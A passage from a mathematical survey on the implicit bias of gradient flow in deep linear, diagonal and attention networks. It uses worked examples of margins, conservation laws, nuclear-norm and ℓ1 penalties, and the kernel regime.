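For the training point $(1,2)$ with label $+1$, that predictor is again $(0.2,0.4)$, and the new input $(1,-0.7)$ still gets an output of $-0.08$ and a negative label. A two-layer network with one hidden unit computes this predictor with the smallest weight norm when $W_1=(0.299,\,0.598)$ and $W_2=0.669$. The table compares the weight norm this predictor needs with the norm needed for $(0.8,0.1)$, the solution under rescaled coordinates.

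| Layers | Cost of $(0.2,\,0.4)$ | Cost of $(0.8,\,0.1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.60 |
| 10 | 8.51 | 9.58 |

The ratio between the two costs shrinks with depth, from 3.25 to 1.13, but the order never changes.

### Balance and alignment

Gradient flow arrives at weights of this form because of a conservation law. For the exponential loss, let $g=\sum_i e^{-q_i}y_ix_i$, which is the velocity $\beta$ would have if we trained it directly. By the chain rule,

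$$\frac{dW_k}{dt}=\big(W_{k+1}^\top\cdots W_L^\top\big)\,g^\top\,\big(W_1^\top\cdots W_{k-1}^\top\big).$$

Multiplying the equation for layer $k+1$ by $W_{k+1}^\top$ on the left gives the same matrix as multiplying the equation for layer $k$ by $W_k^\top$ on the right. Adding the transpose of this identity to itself shows that

$$W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1}-W_kW_k^\top$$

does not change during training. Taking the trace, the difference between the squared norms of two neighbouring layers is also constant.

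Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, used this law to describe the layers late in training. If the conserved matrices are all zero, neighbouring layers have the same singular values, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions. The last layer is a single row and has only one nonzero singular value, so every layer has rank one. For other starting weights, the layers may not have rank one, but a layer's squared Frobenius norm exceeds the square of its largest singular value by at most a constant $D$ that depends only on those weights. If $D=1$ and a layer's squared norm has grown to 100, at least 99% of it comes from the largest singular value. A similar bound shows that neighbouring layers line up as they grow.

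The same paper proves that gradient flow drives the loss to 0 and the norm of every layer to infinity if the data are separable, the initial gradient is not zero, and the initial average loss is no higher than that of the predictor $\beta=0$. This loss condition is much weaker than that of the general theorem on homogeneous networks, which applies only once the total loss is below $\ell(0)$.

Some condition on the initial weights is necessary. Suppose the only training input is the number 1, with label $+1$, and the network has two layers of one weight each, initialized at $1$ and $-1$. The conservation law keeps the squares of the weights equal, so both weights shrink towards zero and the loss never falls below that of the zero predictor. Logistic regression on the same data drives the loss to zero from any starting point.

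Three papers were needed to prove, without strong assumptions, that the predictor converges to the maximum $\ell_2$-margin direction. Gunasekar and colleagues assumed that the loss tends to 0 and that the weights and the gradients converge in direction. In 2018, Ji and Telgarsky instead assumed that the support vectors span the same space as the whole data set, and proved the result for almost all such data. Their 2020 paper, which gave the general proof of directional convergence, removed that assumption too. The 2018 paper also covers gradient descent on the logistic loss with suitably decreasing step sizes. In its experiments on synthetic data, a one-layer and a four-layer network converged to the same separating line.

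Depth can make the predictor's direction converge much more slowly. The gradient for $W_1$ is a column vector times $g^\top$, and with a single training point $g$ is a multiple of $x$, so the part of $W_1$ perpendicular to $x$ never changes. The rest of $W_1$ grows only like the $L$-th root of the score, because the $L$ layers share the growth equally. In this example, the distance between the predictor's direction and its limit therefore shrinks like $(\log t)^{-1/L}$, compared with $1/\log t$ for logistic regression.

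If a balanced two-layer network starts with the predictor $(3,-1)$, its predicted label for the new input flips to negative when the training score passes 319. In logistic regression with the same start, the label flips at 47.25. Starting from $(0.3,-0.1)$ lowers these thresholds to 31.9 for the network and 4.7 for logistic regression. At a score of 31.9, the loss is about $10^{-14}$.

### A global optimum in weight space

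Vardi and colleagues prove that, for fully connected linear networks of any depth, gradient flow converges in direction to a global optimum of the parameter-space maximum-margin problem if the total loss ever falls below $\ell(0)$. Convergence to the best predictor does not by itself imply this. Their proof combines the conservation law with Ji and Telgarsky's alignment result. The result also follows directly from the KKT equations.

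At a KKT point, the weights satisfy the velocity equation above with $W_k$ in place of $dW_k/dt$ and $h=\sum_i\lambda_iy_ix_i$ in place of $g$. Write $p=W_L\cdots W_2$, a row vector. The equation for the first layer is $W_1=p^\top h^\top$, and multiplying it by $p$ gives

$$\beta^\top=pW_1=\lVert p\rVert^2\,h^\top .$$

The scores are positive, so $p$ is not zero, and $\beta$ is a combination of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. These are the KKT conditions of the hard-margin support vector machine. That problem is convex, so $\beta$ is its solution $\hat\beta$. The multiplication that produced the conservation law now gives $W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1}=W_kW_k^\top$ exactly, so the layers have equal norms and rank one, and they are aligned. The sum of their squared norms is $L\lVert\hat\beta\rVert^{2/L}$, which is the minimum.

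The flat spot described earlier, where two zero weights keep one coordinate of $\beta$ at zero, can't occur at such a point because every coordinate of $\beta$ depends on the same vector $p$. The weights and the predictor agree here because the network is fully connected; linearity alone is not enough.

### Layers of unequal size

Like the lopsided neuron described earlier, a network with unequal layers can compute the best predictor with larger weights than necessary. Multiplying $W_1$ by 10 and dividing $W_2$ by 10 in the two-layer network above leaves the predictor at $(0.2,0.4)$ and its margin at 2.24, but raises the squared norm of the weights from 0.89 to 44.7. The parameter-space margin therefore falls from 1.118 to 0.022, about 2% of its maximum.

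Gradient flow corrects this imbalance very slowly. The squared norms of the two layers differ by 44.7 throughout training, so their ratio approaches 1 only because both grow. When the ratio has fallen to 2, the parameter-space margin is 94% of its maximum, the training score is 141, and the loss is about $4\times10^{-62}$. The predictor's direction stays the same throughout.

Ji and Telgarsky's 2018 paper also uses a margin that such imbalances don't affect, because each layer is divided by its own Frobenius norm before the smallest score is computed. For this network, that margin is 2.24 with or without the factors of 10. Its maximum over all weights equals the maximum $\ell_2$ margin in predictor space, and gradient flow approaches this maximum under the paper's assumptions.

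Weighting whole layers differently has no effect on the predictor in the limit. Suppose that we multiply the output of layer $l$ by a fixed number $s_l>0$ and train the $W_l$ as before. The network then computes $\beta^\top=s\,W_L\cdots W_1$ with $s=\prod_l s_l$, and the induced penalty becomes

$$R(\beta)=L\left(\frac{\lVert\beta\rVert}{s}\right)^{2/L}.$$

This still depends only on $\lVert\beta\rVert$ and increases with it. Separate learning rates $\eta_l$ for the layers have the same effect, with $s_l=\sqrt{\eta_l}$. If the first of two layers has 16 times the learning rate of the second, its squared norm in the limit is 16 times as large, but the network still computes a multiple of $(0.2,0.4)$. Earlier, the same ratio between the learning rates of two input coordinates gave $(0.8,0.1)$ and flipped the new input's label, because a factor on a coordinate stretches the space of predictors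 in one direction instead of multiplying the whole of $\beta$, as a factor on a layer does.

The rates must be positive, however small. If we freeze the first layer at an invertible matrix $A$ and train only the second, the squared norm of the second-layer weights that produce a predictor $\beta$ is $\beta^\top(A^\top A)^{-1}\beta$, which generally depends on the direction of $\beta$ as well as its length. Training then has the same kind of bias as with rescaled coordinates.

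### Several outputs

A network with $C$ outputs computes $x\mapsto Bx$, where the matrix $B$ has one row per output. If we train $B$ directly, its entries are the weights, and gradient descent on separable data maximises the margin relative to the Frobenius norm. This is the logistic regression result applied to a longer weight vector.

With $L$ layers the cheapest weights depend on the singular values $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$ of $B$. Ongie and Parhi recall the formula from the literature on matrix factorisation. For the plain sum of squared weights, it reads

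$$R(B)=L\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/L}.$$

The sum is the $2/L$-th power of the Schatten-$2/L$ quasi-norm, where the Schatten-$p$ quantity of a matrix is $(\sum_i\sigma_i^p)^{1/p}$. For $p=2$ it is the Frobenius norm, and for $p=1$ it is the nuclear norm $\lVert B\rVert_*$, the sum of the singular values. For $p<1$ it is called a quasi-norm because it violates the triangle inequality.

In the two-layer case a short calculation gives the formula. Write the singular value decomposition of $B=W_2W_1$ as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ have perpendicular columns of length 1 and $\Sigma$ is diagonal. Then

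$$\sum_i\sigma_i=\operatorname{tr}\big(U^\top W_2W_1V\big)\le\lVert W_2\rVert_F\lVert W_1\rVert_F\le\tfrac12\big(\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2\big).$$

The choice $W_2=U\Sigma^{1/2}$ and $W_1=\Sigma^{1/2}V^\top$ attains the bound, which requires at least as many hidden units as the rank of $B$.

A matrix with one row has only one nonzero singular value, $\lVert\beta\rVert$, so every Schatten quantity equals the Euclidean norm. Depth therefore matters only when there are several outputs. For example, $\mathrm{diag}(1,1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(\sqrt2,0)$ have the same Frobenius norm, but their nuclear norms are 2 and $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The table gives $R(B)$ for these two matrices and for the $2\times2$ matrix of ones, whose only nonzero singular value is 2.

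| Layers | $\mathrm{diag}(1,1)$ | $\mathrm{diag}(1.41,0)$ | All ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.78 | 4.76 |
| 10 | 20 | 10.7 | 11.5 |

As $L$ grows, $R(B)/L$ approaches the rank of $B$, which is 2 for the first matrix and 1 for the others. With more than two layers, the penalty $R$ is not convex. At depth 3, for example, it is 4.76 for both $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0,2)$, but 6 for their average, $\mathrm{diag}(1,1)$.

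These differences can change the learned function. Suppose the two outputs correspond to separate yes-or-no questions. The training set contains $(1,0)$, labeled $+1$ for the first question only, and $(0,1)$, labeled $+1$ for the second question only. The constraints are $B_{11}\ge1$ and $B_{22}\ge1$, and the off-diagonal entries are free. The entry $B_{21}$ is the network's output for the second question on the input $(1,0)$, a case the training data do not label.

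Under the Frobenius norm the solution is $\mathrm{diag}(1,1)$, so $B_{21}=0$. Under the nuclear norm every matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&a\\a&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad -1\le a\le1,$$

is a solution, since its singular values $1+a$ and $1-a$ always add up to 2, and no admissible matrix has a smaller nuclear norm. With three layers, the cost is lowest at $a=1$ and $a=-1$, where the matrix has rank one and the network gives a definite answer to the second question.

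These are the global minimisers, and gradient flow need not reach them when there are several outputs. The conservation law still holds, because its derivation does not depend on the number of outputs. In the limit, the layers are balanced and share singular values, so the weights have the smallest sum of squares among all weights that compute the same matrix. But the last layer now has several rows, so balance no longer implies rank one, and a different matrix may satisfy the same constraints with a smaller sum of squared weights. If all three layers start as the same positive multiple of the identity matrix, they remain multiples of it. The network then converges in direction to $\mathrm{diag}(1,1)$, for which the sum of squared weights is 6, while the minimum is 4.76.

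In the two-layer network, the starting weights can determine which of the tied solutions gradient descent reaches. If the rows of $W_2$ start as vectors $a_1$ and $a_2$, and $W_1=W_2^\top$, then each row keeps its direction as it grows. The limit is the matrix above, with $a$ equal to the cosine of the angle between $a_1$ and $a_2$.

Gunasekar and colleagues concluded in 2018 from results on a related matrix problem that two-layer networks have a nuclear-norm bias. They only suspected that deeper networks have a bias towards sparse singular values that strengthens with depth. The formula for $R(B)$ determines which matrix minimizes $R$ at each depth, but it does not determine where training ends, as the example with identity matrices shows.

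### Key and query matrices in attention

The same contrast between one matrix and a product of two appears in transformers, the networks behind current language models. An attention layer in a transformer takes a sequence of vectors $x_1,\dots,x_T$, called tokens, and a query vector $z$. It gives each token a similarity score $x_t^\top Wz$ with $W=KQ^\top$, where $K$ is the key matrix and $Q$ the query matrix. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, each proportional to the exponential of its score. The layer outputs the weighted average of the tokens.

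Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, study one such layer followed by a fixed linear output $v$. They call a token optimal for a training sequence with label $Y$ if it has the largest value of $Y\,v\cdot x_t$ in that sequence. The layer can only average tokens, so the loss is lowest when all the weight is on the optimal token. The softmax reaches a weight of exactly 1 only in the limit of infinite scores, so lowering the loss towards its infimum requires $W$ to grow without bound. The margin constraints compare tokens within a sequence:

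$$(x_{\text{opt}}-x_t)^\top W z\ge 1\quad\text{for every other token } t \text{ of every training sequence.}$$

Under these constraints, training $W$ directly corresponds to minimising $\lVert W\rVert_F$. Training $K$ and $Q$ separately corresponds to minimising $\tfrac12(\lVert K\rVert_F^2+\lVert Q\rVert_F^2)$, whose smallest value for a given $W$ is the nuclear norm $\lVert W\rVert_*$, as in a two-layer linear network. If $K$ and $Q$ have $m$ columns, $W$ has rank at most $m$. Here the exponential tail comes from the softmax, so the result does not need an exponential-tailed loss and holds even for $\ell(q)=-q$.

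Tarzanagh and colleagues prove this correspondence for both versions, but for the regularisation path rather than gradient descent. This path is the sequence of solutions that minimise the loss under a bound on the weight norm, as that bound grows to infinity. The theorem assumes that $v$ stays fixed, that each sequence has a unique optimal token, and that some $W$ satisfies the constraints. The last assumption holds for almost all data sets of $n$ sequences of $T$ tokens in $d$ dimensions once $d\ge\max(T-1,n)$. Tarzanagh and colleagues keep $v$ fixed partly because a trained output layer could fit the data by itself, which would reveal little about attention.

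Their theorems on gradient descent cover only direct training of $W$. Gradient descent converges to the Frobenius solution if the first step separates the optimal tokens from the others, the second step starts far enough from zero, and the later steps preserve a positive margin. Otherwise it can converge to the maximum-margin direction for other tokens. Such a direction can attract gradient descent if each chosen token has a higher value of $Y\,v\cdot x_t$ than the tokens that lie exactly on its margin, even if a token further away has a higher value still.

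For separately trained $K$ and $Q$, the paper relies on experiments, in which $KQ^\top$ moved towards the nuclear-norm solution, while a directly trained $W$ moved towards the Frobenius-norm one. With five random sequences of five tokens and 500 trials per setting, the share of runs that found the globally optimal direction approached 100% as $d$ grew, both for separately trained $K$ and $Q$ and for directly trained $W$.

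Sheen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention*, studied gradient flow on the exponential loss with the key and query matrices $K$ and $Q$ trained separately. They proved that when gradient flow attains the minimal loss on data that satisfy a separability condition, it also minimises the nuclear norm of the product of the two matrices. The proof requires diagonal key and query matrices, or starting matrices whose singular directions align suitably with the data, a strong requirement that ordinary random starting weights do not meet.

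*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) trains the token vectors and a special vector that serves as the query, whereas most earlier results trained only the attention weights. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) studies squared loss in a minimal attention model that must find a matching token and copy from it. Under technical assumptions, the combined key-query matrix converges in direction to a maximum-margin solution and its norm grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, even though squared loss often has minimisers with finite weights.

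*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) drops the fixed output layer and trains the attention scores jointly with the value matrix, which determines what each token contributes to the output. Gradient flow then concentrates the attention on few tokens, even when more evenly spread attention could represent the same predictor. As with the nuclear norm, training favours particular weights among those that compute the same function because of how the network multiplies them together, although this result is not a margin theorem.

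## Diagonal linear networks and the scale of the initial weights

In a fully connected linear network, every coordinate of $\beta$ passes through the same matrices. In a diagonal linear network, the coordinates do not mix until the output. Each hidden unit multiplies a single value from the layer before it by one weight, and the output unit adds up the results. With $L$ weight vectors $w_1,\dots,w_L$, each as long as the input, the network computes

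$$\beta=w_1\circ w_2\circ\cdots\circ w_L,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta_j=w_{1,j}\,w_{2,j}\cdots w_{L,j}.$$

This network is homogeneous of order $L$ and can compute every linear predictor. In *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026) use it as a simplified model of the product of key and query matrices in attention. The network is mainly a test case for theory, because with two layers the course of training has an explicit formula.

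### A penalty that favours zeros

The squared norm of the weights is a sum with a separate part for each coordinate. To compute $\beta_j$, the network needs $L$ numbers whose product is $\beta_j$, and the comparison of arithmetic and geometric means used for fully connected networks shows that their sum of squares is smallest when they all have magnitude $|\beta_j|^{1/L}$. The induced penalty is therefore

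$$R(\beta)=L\sum_j|\beta_j|^{2/L}=L\,\lVert\beta\rVert_{2/L}^{2/L},\qquad\text{where}\quad \lVert\beta\rVert_p=\Big(\sum_j|\beta_j|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Gunasekar and colleagues showed that the minimum-norm weights compute the predictor with the smallest $\lVert\beta\rVert_{2/L}$ under the margin constraints. This is the Euclidean norm for one layer and the $\ell_1$ norm for two. With more layers it is only a quasi-norm, and the penalty is not convex. As $L$ grows, $R(\beta)/L$ approaches the number of nonzero coordinates.

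For the training point $(1,2)$ with label $+1$, a two-layer network must minimise $|\beta_1|+|\beta_2|$ subject to $\beta_1+2\beta_2\ge1$. A unit of $\beta_2$ raises the score by 2 and a unit of $\beta_1$ raises it by only 1, at the same cost, so the solution puts everything on the second coordinate:

$$\beta=(0,\,0.5).$$

The growing set is now a diamond, and it touches the line at a corner. The decision boundary is the horizontal axis, which is 2 away from the training point, while the maximum possible distance is 2.24. The new input $(1,-0.7)$ gets an output of $-0.35$ and a negative label. The table shows the cost of this predictor, of the maximum $\ell_2$-margin predictor, and of $(1,0)$, whose boundary is only 1 away from the training point.

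| Layers | Cost of $(0.2,\,0.4)$ | Cost of $(0,\,0.5)$ | Cost of $(1,\,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.65 | 1.89 | 3 |
| 10 | 15.6 | 8.71 | 10 |

With ten layers, even $(1,0)$ is cheaper than the maximum $\ell_2$-margin predictor.

### A coordinate that never moves

Gradient flow does not always find the cheapest weights. Vardi and colleagues prove this with the same training point and a two-layer network that starts from $w_1=w_2=(1,0)$. The chain rule gives the velocities

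$$\frac{dw_{1,j}}{dt}=e^{-q}x_j\,w_{2,j},\qquad \frac{dw_{2,j}}{dt}=e^{-q}x_j\,w_{1,j}.$$

Both weights of the second coordinate are zero, so their velocities are zero and they never move. The two weights of the first coordinate grow together without bound. The loss tends to 0, and the weights converge in direction to $w_1=w_2=(1,0)$. The predictor therefore converges in direction to $(1,0)$, which labels the new input positive.

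These weights are a KKT point, since they satisfy $w_{1,j}=\lambda x_jw_{2,j}$ and $w_{2,j}=\lambda x_jw_{1,j}$ with $\lambda=1$. But they are not even a local optimum of the parameter-space problem. For a small $\varepsilon>0$, consider

$$w_1'=w_2'=\big(\sqrt{1-\varepsilon},\ \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}\big).$$

The score is $(1-\varepsilon)+2\cdot\varepsilon/2=1$, so the constraint still holds. The squared norm is $2(1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/2)=2-\varepsilon$, down from 2. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the predictor is $(0.9,0.05)$ and the squared norm is 1.9. As $\varepsilon$ increases to 1, the squared norm falls steadily to 1 and the predictor reaches $(0,0.5)$, the global optimum.

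Gradient flow misses this path because it begins with a flat spot of the kind described earlier.

The loss of margin can be arbitrarily large. If the training point is $(1,100)$, the same start leads to weights with squared norm 2, while the optimum has squared norm 0.02. Vardi and colleagues note that small changes to the training data do not remove the problem. They do not estimate how often random starting weights lead to it, and weights that are exactly zero in both layers are a special case.

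Starting close to zero can have much the same effect in practice. Suppose the second coordinate starts at 0.1 in both layers instead of 0. Each weight grows in proportion to its own size, so the logarithm of the second coordinate grows twice as fast as that of the first, and $\beta_2=0.01\,\beta_1^2$ throughout training. The second coordinate eventually dominates, and the limit is $(0,0.5)$. But the new input's label changes from positive to negative only when the training score passes 551, at a loss of about $10^{-239}$.

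### Two layers and three layers

Vardi and colleagues also prove a positive result for two-layer linear networks in which any connections may be missing but no two share a weight. If gradient flow converges in direction to a KKT point at which every hidden unit has nonzero incoming weights, that point is a global optimum in parameter space. For a diagonal network, the predictor then has the maximum $\ell_1$ margin.

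The KKT equations show why in the diagonal case. With $h=\sum_i\lambda_iy_ix_i$ as before, they become

$$w_{1,j}=h_j\,w_{2,j}\quad\text{and}\quad w_{2,j}=h_j\,w_{1,j},\qquad\text{so}\qquad w_{1,j}=h_j^2\,w_{1,j}.$$

Either both weights of coordinate $j$ are zero, or $h_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and $\beta_j$ has the same sign as $h_j$. The KKT conditions of the $\ell_1$ problem in predictor space require the same of the nonzero coordinates. They also require $|h_j|\le1$ wherever $\beta_j=0$, which the equations for the weights do not. If no coordinate is zero, the two sets of conditions are the same, and the predictor is optimal because the $\ell_1$ problem is convex. At the point where training got stuck, $h=(1,2)$, so the second coordinate violates the bound $|h_j|\le1$.

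Vardi and colleagues defend their assumption by observing that gradient descent often converges to networks without zero units. This observation supports the assumption less well for diagonal networks, because the $\ell_1$ penalty favours predictors with zero coordinates, and at a KKT point each zero coordinate corresponds to a hidden unit with zero weights. For the training point $(1,2)$, $h$ is a multiple of $(1,2)$, so its two entries cannot both have magnitude 1. Every KKT point therefore has a zero unit, including the optimum $(0,0.5)$, and the theorem does not apply to this example.

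With three or more layers, the guarantee fails even when all weights are nonzero. Vardi and colleagues take the training point $(1,1)$ with label $+1$ and start every weight at 1. The two coordinates stay equal, so the predictor converges in direction to $(0.5,0.5)$, which is the maximum $\ell_2$-margin predictor for this point. Changing the predictor to $\big(\tfrac{1+\varepsilon}2,\tfrac{1-\varepsilon}2\big)$ keeps the score at 1 but lowers the penalty, because the power $2/L$ is less than 1 and so, for a fixed sum, the penalty is lower when the coordinates are unequal. With three layers, the penalty is 3.780 at $\varepsilon=0$, 3.776 at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 3 at $\varepsilon=1$. With two layers, it is 2 at every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1.

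A small change in the initial weights breaks the tie, but only after very long training. If the first coordinate's three weights start at 1.01 instead of 1, the limit is $(1,0)$, but the first coordinate of the predictor becomes twice as large as the second only when the loss has fallen to about $10^{-11{,}800}$.

With three layers, a coordinate that starts near zero can also stay near zero forever. Suppose the training point is again $(1,2)$ and all three layers start at $(1,0.1)$. The reciprocal of each weight of coordinate $j$ now falls at the rate $e^{-q}x_j$. As the first coordinate's weights grow to infinity, their reciprocal falls from 1 to 0, while the reciprocal for the second coordinate falls only from 10 to 8. The second coordinate's weights therefore never exceed 0.125, and the predictor converges in direction to $(1,0)$. The same happens whenever the second coordinate starts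 below 0.5. With three layers, $(1,0)$ is a local minimum of the weight norm at fixed margin, because increasing the second coordinate from 0 to $\eta$ adds an amount of order $\eta^{2/3}$ to the squared norm, and the smaller first coordinate that this allows reduces it only by an amount of order $\eta$.

Vardi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for linear networks of every depth, including those with shared weights. If we hold all layers but one fixed at the KKT point, the remaining layer has the smallest norm that satisfies the constraints. The scores are linear in the weights of a single layer, so the problem for that layer is convex. Any improvement must therefore change at least two layers at once. The stuck point $w_1=w_2=(1,0)$ satisfies this condition, since the second entry of $w_1$ has no effect while the second entry of $w_2$ is zero.

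### A learning rate that grows with the coordinate

The two-layer network can reach very different predictors because each coordinate has, in effect, its own changing learning rate. Multiplying $w_{1,j}$ by a number and dividing $w_{2,j}$ by it leaves the predictor and the loss unchanged. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) derives conservation laws from such symmetries: gradient flow moves at right angles to the direction in which the symmetry shifts the weights. Here this direction is $(w_{1,j},-w_{2,j})$, so the quantity

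$$\kappa_j=w_{1,j}^2-w_{2,j}^2$$

stays constant during training. It is a separate conserved quantity for each coordinate.

With $g=\sum_ie^{-q_i}y_ix_i$ as before, the chain rule gives $d\beta_j/dt=(w_{1,j}^2+w_{2,j}^2)\,g_j$. Since $(w_{1,j}^2+w_{2,j}^2)^2=\kappa_j^2+4\beta_j^2$,

$$\frac{d\beta_j}{dt}=\sqrt{\kappa_j^2+4\beta_j^2}\;\,g_j .$$

This flow depends on the weights only through the constants $\kappa_j$. *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* (2025) studies when training a network's weights leads to a self-contained flow of this kind in a smaller set of variables. Jacobs and colleagues derive the same square-root factor for the diagonal network.

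While $|\beta_j|$ is much smaller than $|\kappa_j|$, the learning rate stays close to $|\kappa_j|$. If all the $|\kappa_j|$ are equal, the network behaves like logistic regression and moves towards the maximum $\ell_2$-margin predictor. If they differ, it behaves like the model with rescaled coordinates, where $s_j^2=|\kappa_j|$.

Once $|\beta_j|$ is much larger than $|\kappa_j|$, the learning rate is about $2|\beta_j|$, so coordinates grow in proportion to their size and the largest outgrow the rest. Let $G_j$ be the integral of $g_j$ over time. For large coordinates, $\log|\beta_j|$ is about $2|G_j|$, so the coordinates that survive in the limit all have nearly the largest $|G_j|$. In the limit, dividing $G$ by this largest value gives a combination of support vectors with entries of magnitude 1 at the surviving coordinates and at most 1 elsewhere. This satisfies all the KKT conditions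 of the $\ell_1$ problem, including the one that the weights alone do not enforce. Gradient flow in a two-layer network therefore reaches the maximum $\ell_1$ margin if every $\kappa_j$ is nonzero and the loss tends to 0.

### The kernel regime

In the kernel regime, the weights move so little, relative to their initial size, that the network acts like a linear model with fixed features. The features of an input are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to the weights, evaluated at the initial weights. In *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020) study when a diagonal network trained on the exponential loss is in this regime and when it leaves. They call the opposite extreme, in which the features change, the rich regime.

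Moroshko and colleagues write the predictor as $\beta=u_+^L-u_-^L$, with powers taken entry by entry, and start every entry of both vectors at the same number $\alpha$. The initial predictor is then zero for every $\alpha$. With two layers, this is the product network with $w_1=u_++u_-$ and $w_2=u_+-u_-$, except that training runs at a different speed, so training starts at $w_1=(2\alpha,2\alpha)$ and $w_2=(0,0)$. They prove that the loss tends to 0 from this start on any separable data, for every depth $L\ge 2$.

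A rough calculation shows when the regime ends. The output changes by an amount of order $\alpha^{L-1}\Delta$ when the weights change by a small amount $\Delta$. To reach a score of $q$, the weights must move by about $q/\alpha^{L-1}$, which is a fraction $q/\alpha^L$ of their initial size. The features stay nearly fixed only while this fraction is small. Since the score is roughly the logarithm of $1/\text{loss}$, the network stays in the kernel regime only while

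$$\log\frac1{\text{loss}}\ \ll\ \alpha^L .$$

Large initial weights delay the departure from the kernel regime but do not prevent it. Moroshko and colleagues recall a theorem by Chizat, Oyallon and Bach that a homogeneous network whose initial output is zero behaves like its linearised version as the scale of the initial weights goes to infinity. Under the exponential loss, this holds up to any fixed time but not for all of training. If the scale goes to infinity first and the training time second, the result is the kernel predictor. If the training time goes to infinity first, the KKT theorem for homogeneous networks applies.

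Under squared loss the order makes no difference, because training can stop at finite weights, and the initial scale then has a permanent effect. Two-layer diagonal networks whose initial output is zero approximately minimize the $\ell_2$ norm when $\alpha$ is large, and approach the minimum $\ell_1$ norm only as $\alpha$ tends to 0. Moroshko and colleagues note, citing the same line of work, that a width of $k$ has the same effect as multiplying the initial scale by $\sqrt k$. A very wide network can therefore be in the kernel regime even if its individual weights are small.

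### How small the loss must be

Moroshko and colleagues let the scale $\alpha$ go to infinity and stop training at a loss $\epsilon$ that goes to 0 at the same time. The result depends on how $\log(1/\epsilon)$ compares with $\alpha^L$:

| Growth of $\log(1/\epsilon)$ | Predictor at the stopping point |
|---|---|
| slower than $\alpha^L$ | maximum $\ell_2$ margin |
| equal to $\alpha^L/\mu$ for a fixed $\mu>0$ | smallest $Q_\mu(\beta)$ with every score at least 1 |
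| faster than $\alpha^L$ | maximum $\ell_1$ margin |

The penalty $Q_\mu$ interpolates between the two norms. With two layers,

$$Q_\mu(\beta)=\sum_jq\!\left(\frac{\beta_j}{\mu}\right),\qquad q(z)=2-\sqrt{4+z^2}+z\,\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac z2 .$$

For small $z$, $q(z)$ is close to $z^2/4$, which leads to the $\ell_2$ norm. For large $z$ it grows like $|z|\log|z|$, only slightly faster than $|z|$, and the solution approaches the $\ell_1$ one. The penalty comes from the learning rates of the coordinates. Integrating the equation for $d\beta_j/dt$ with $\kappa_j=4\alpha^2$ gives

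$$\tfrac12\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac{\beta_j}{2\alpha^2}=G_j ,$$

and the left-hand side is half the derivative of $q$ at $\beta_j/\alpha^2$. Since $G$ is a positive combination of training points, this is almost the KKT condition for minimising $Q_\mu$.

A KKT condition allows only support vectors in the combination, but $G$ includes every contribution since training began. It therefore still includes the contribution of an example that had the lowest score early on, even if that example is no longer a support vector. For this reason, Moroshko and colleagues prove the second and third rows of the table only under a stability condition. Roughly, if an example is not a support vector at the end, its score must have stayed clearly above the lowest since the end of the kernel regime. The first row needs no such condition.

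With more than two layers, the third row appears to contradict the $\ell_{2/L}$ penalty. The limit must be a KKT point for the weights, but the maximum $\ell_1$-margin predictor is often not a stationary point of the $\ell_{2/L}$ problem. Moroshko and colleagues conclude that the stability condition fails in those cases, and they leave open which predictor the network then approaches.

The running example has a single training point, so it satisfies the condition automatically and shows the transition exactly. With two layers, $\beta_1=2\alpha^2\sinh s$ and $\beta_2=2\alpha^2\sinh 2s$, where $s$ increases from 0 during training. The ratio $\beta_2/\beta_1=2\cosh s$ starts at 2 and grows to infinity, so the predictor's direction moves from that of $(0.2,0.4)$ toward that of $(0,0.5)$. The table gives the predictor, scaled to a score of 1, at three losses.

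| Initial scale $\alpha$ | Loss $10^{-10}$ | Loss $10^{-100}$ | Loss $10^{-1000}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $(0.200,\,0.400)$ | $(0.196,\,0.402)$ | $(0.125,\,0.438)$ |
| 1 | $(0.125,\,0.438)$ | $(0.045,\,0.477)$ | $(0.015,\,0.493)$ |
| 0.1 | $(0.015,\,0.493)$ | $(0.005,\,0.498)$ | $(0.001,\,0.499)$ |

If the initial weights are ten times as large, the loss must have a hundred times as many zeros after the decimal point to give the same predictor. In the top row, the predictor at a loss of $10^{-10}$ is the maximum $\ell_2$-margin predictor to three decimal places. Vardi gives $10^{-10}$ as an example of a loss at which real training might stop, and concludes that theorems about the limit may not be enough to explain the bias seen in practice.

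The predictors $(0.2,0.4)$ and $(0,0.5)$ label some inputs differently. For example, the first gives $(1,-0.4)$ a positive label and the second gives it a negative one. In this model, this input's label flips when the training score passes $9\alpha^2$, which happens at a loss of about $10^{-4}$ for $\alpha=1$ and about $10^{-391}$ for $\alpha=10$.

*High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the relative sizes of the initial weights also matter. If the two-layer network starts at $w_1=(4,1)$ and $w_2=(0,0)$, then $\kappa=(16,1)$, and the network first moves towards $(0.8,0.1)$, the solution for rescaled coordinates with $s=(4,1)$, which labels the original new input $(1,-0.7)$ positive. The limit is still $(0,0.5)$, which labels that input negative, but the label flips only when the score reaches 351 and the loss is about $3\times10^{-153}$.

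### What the experiments found

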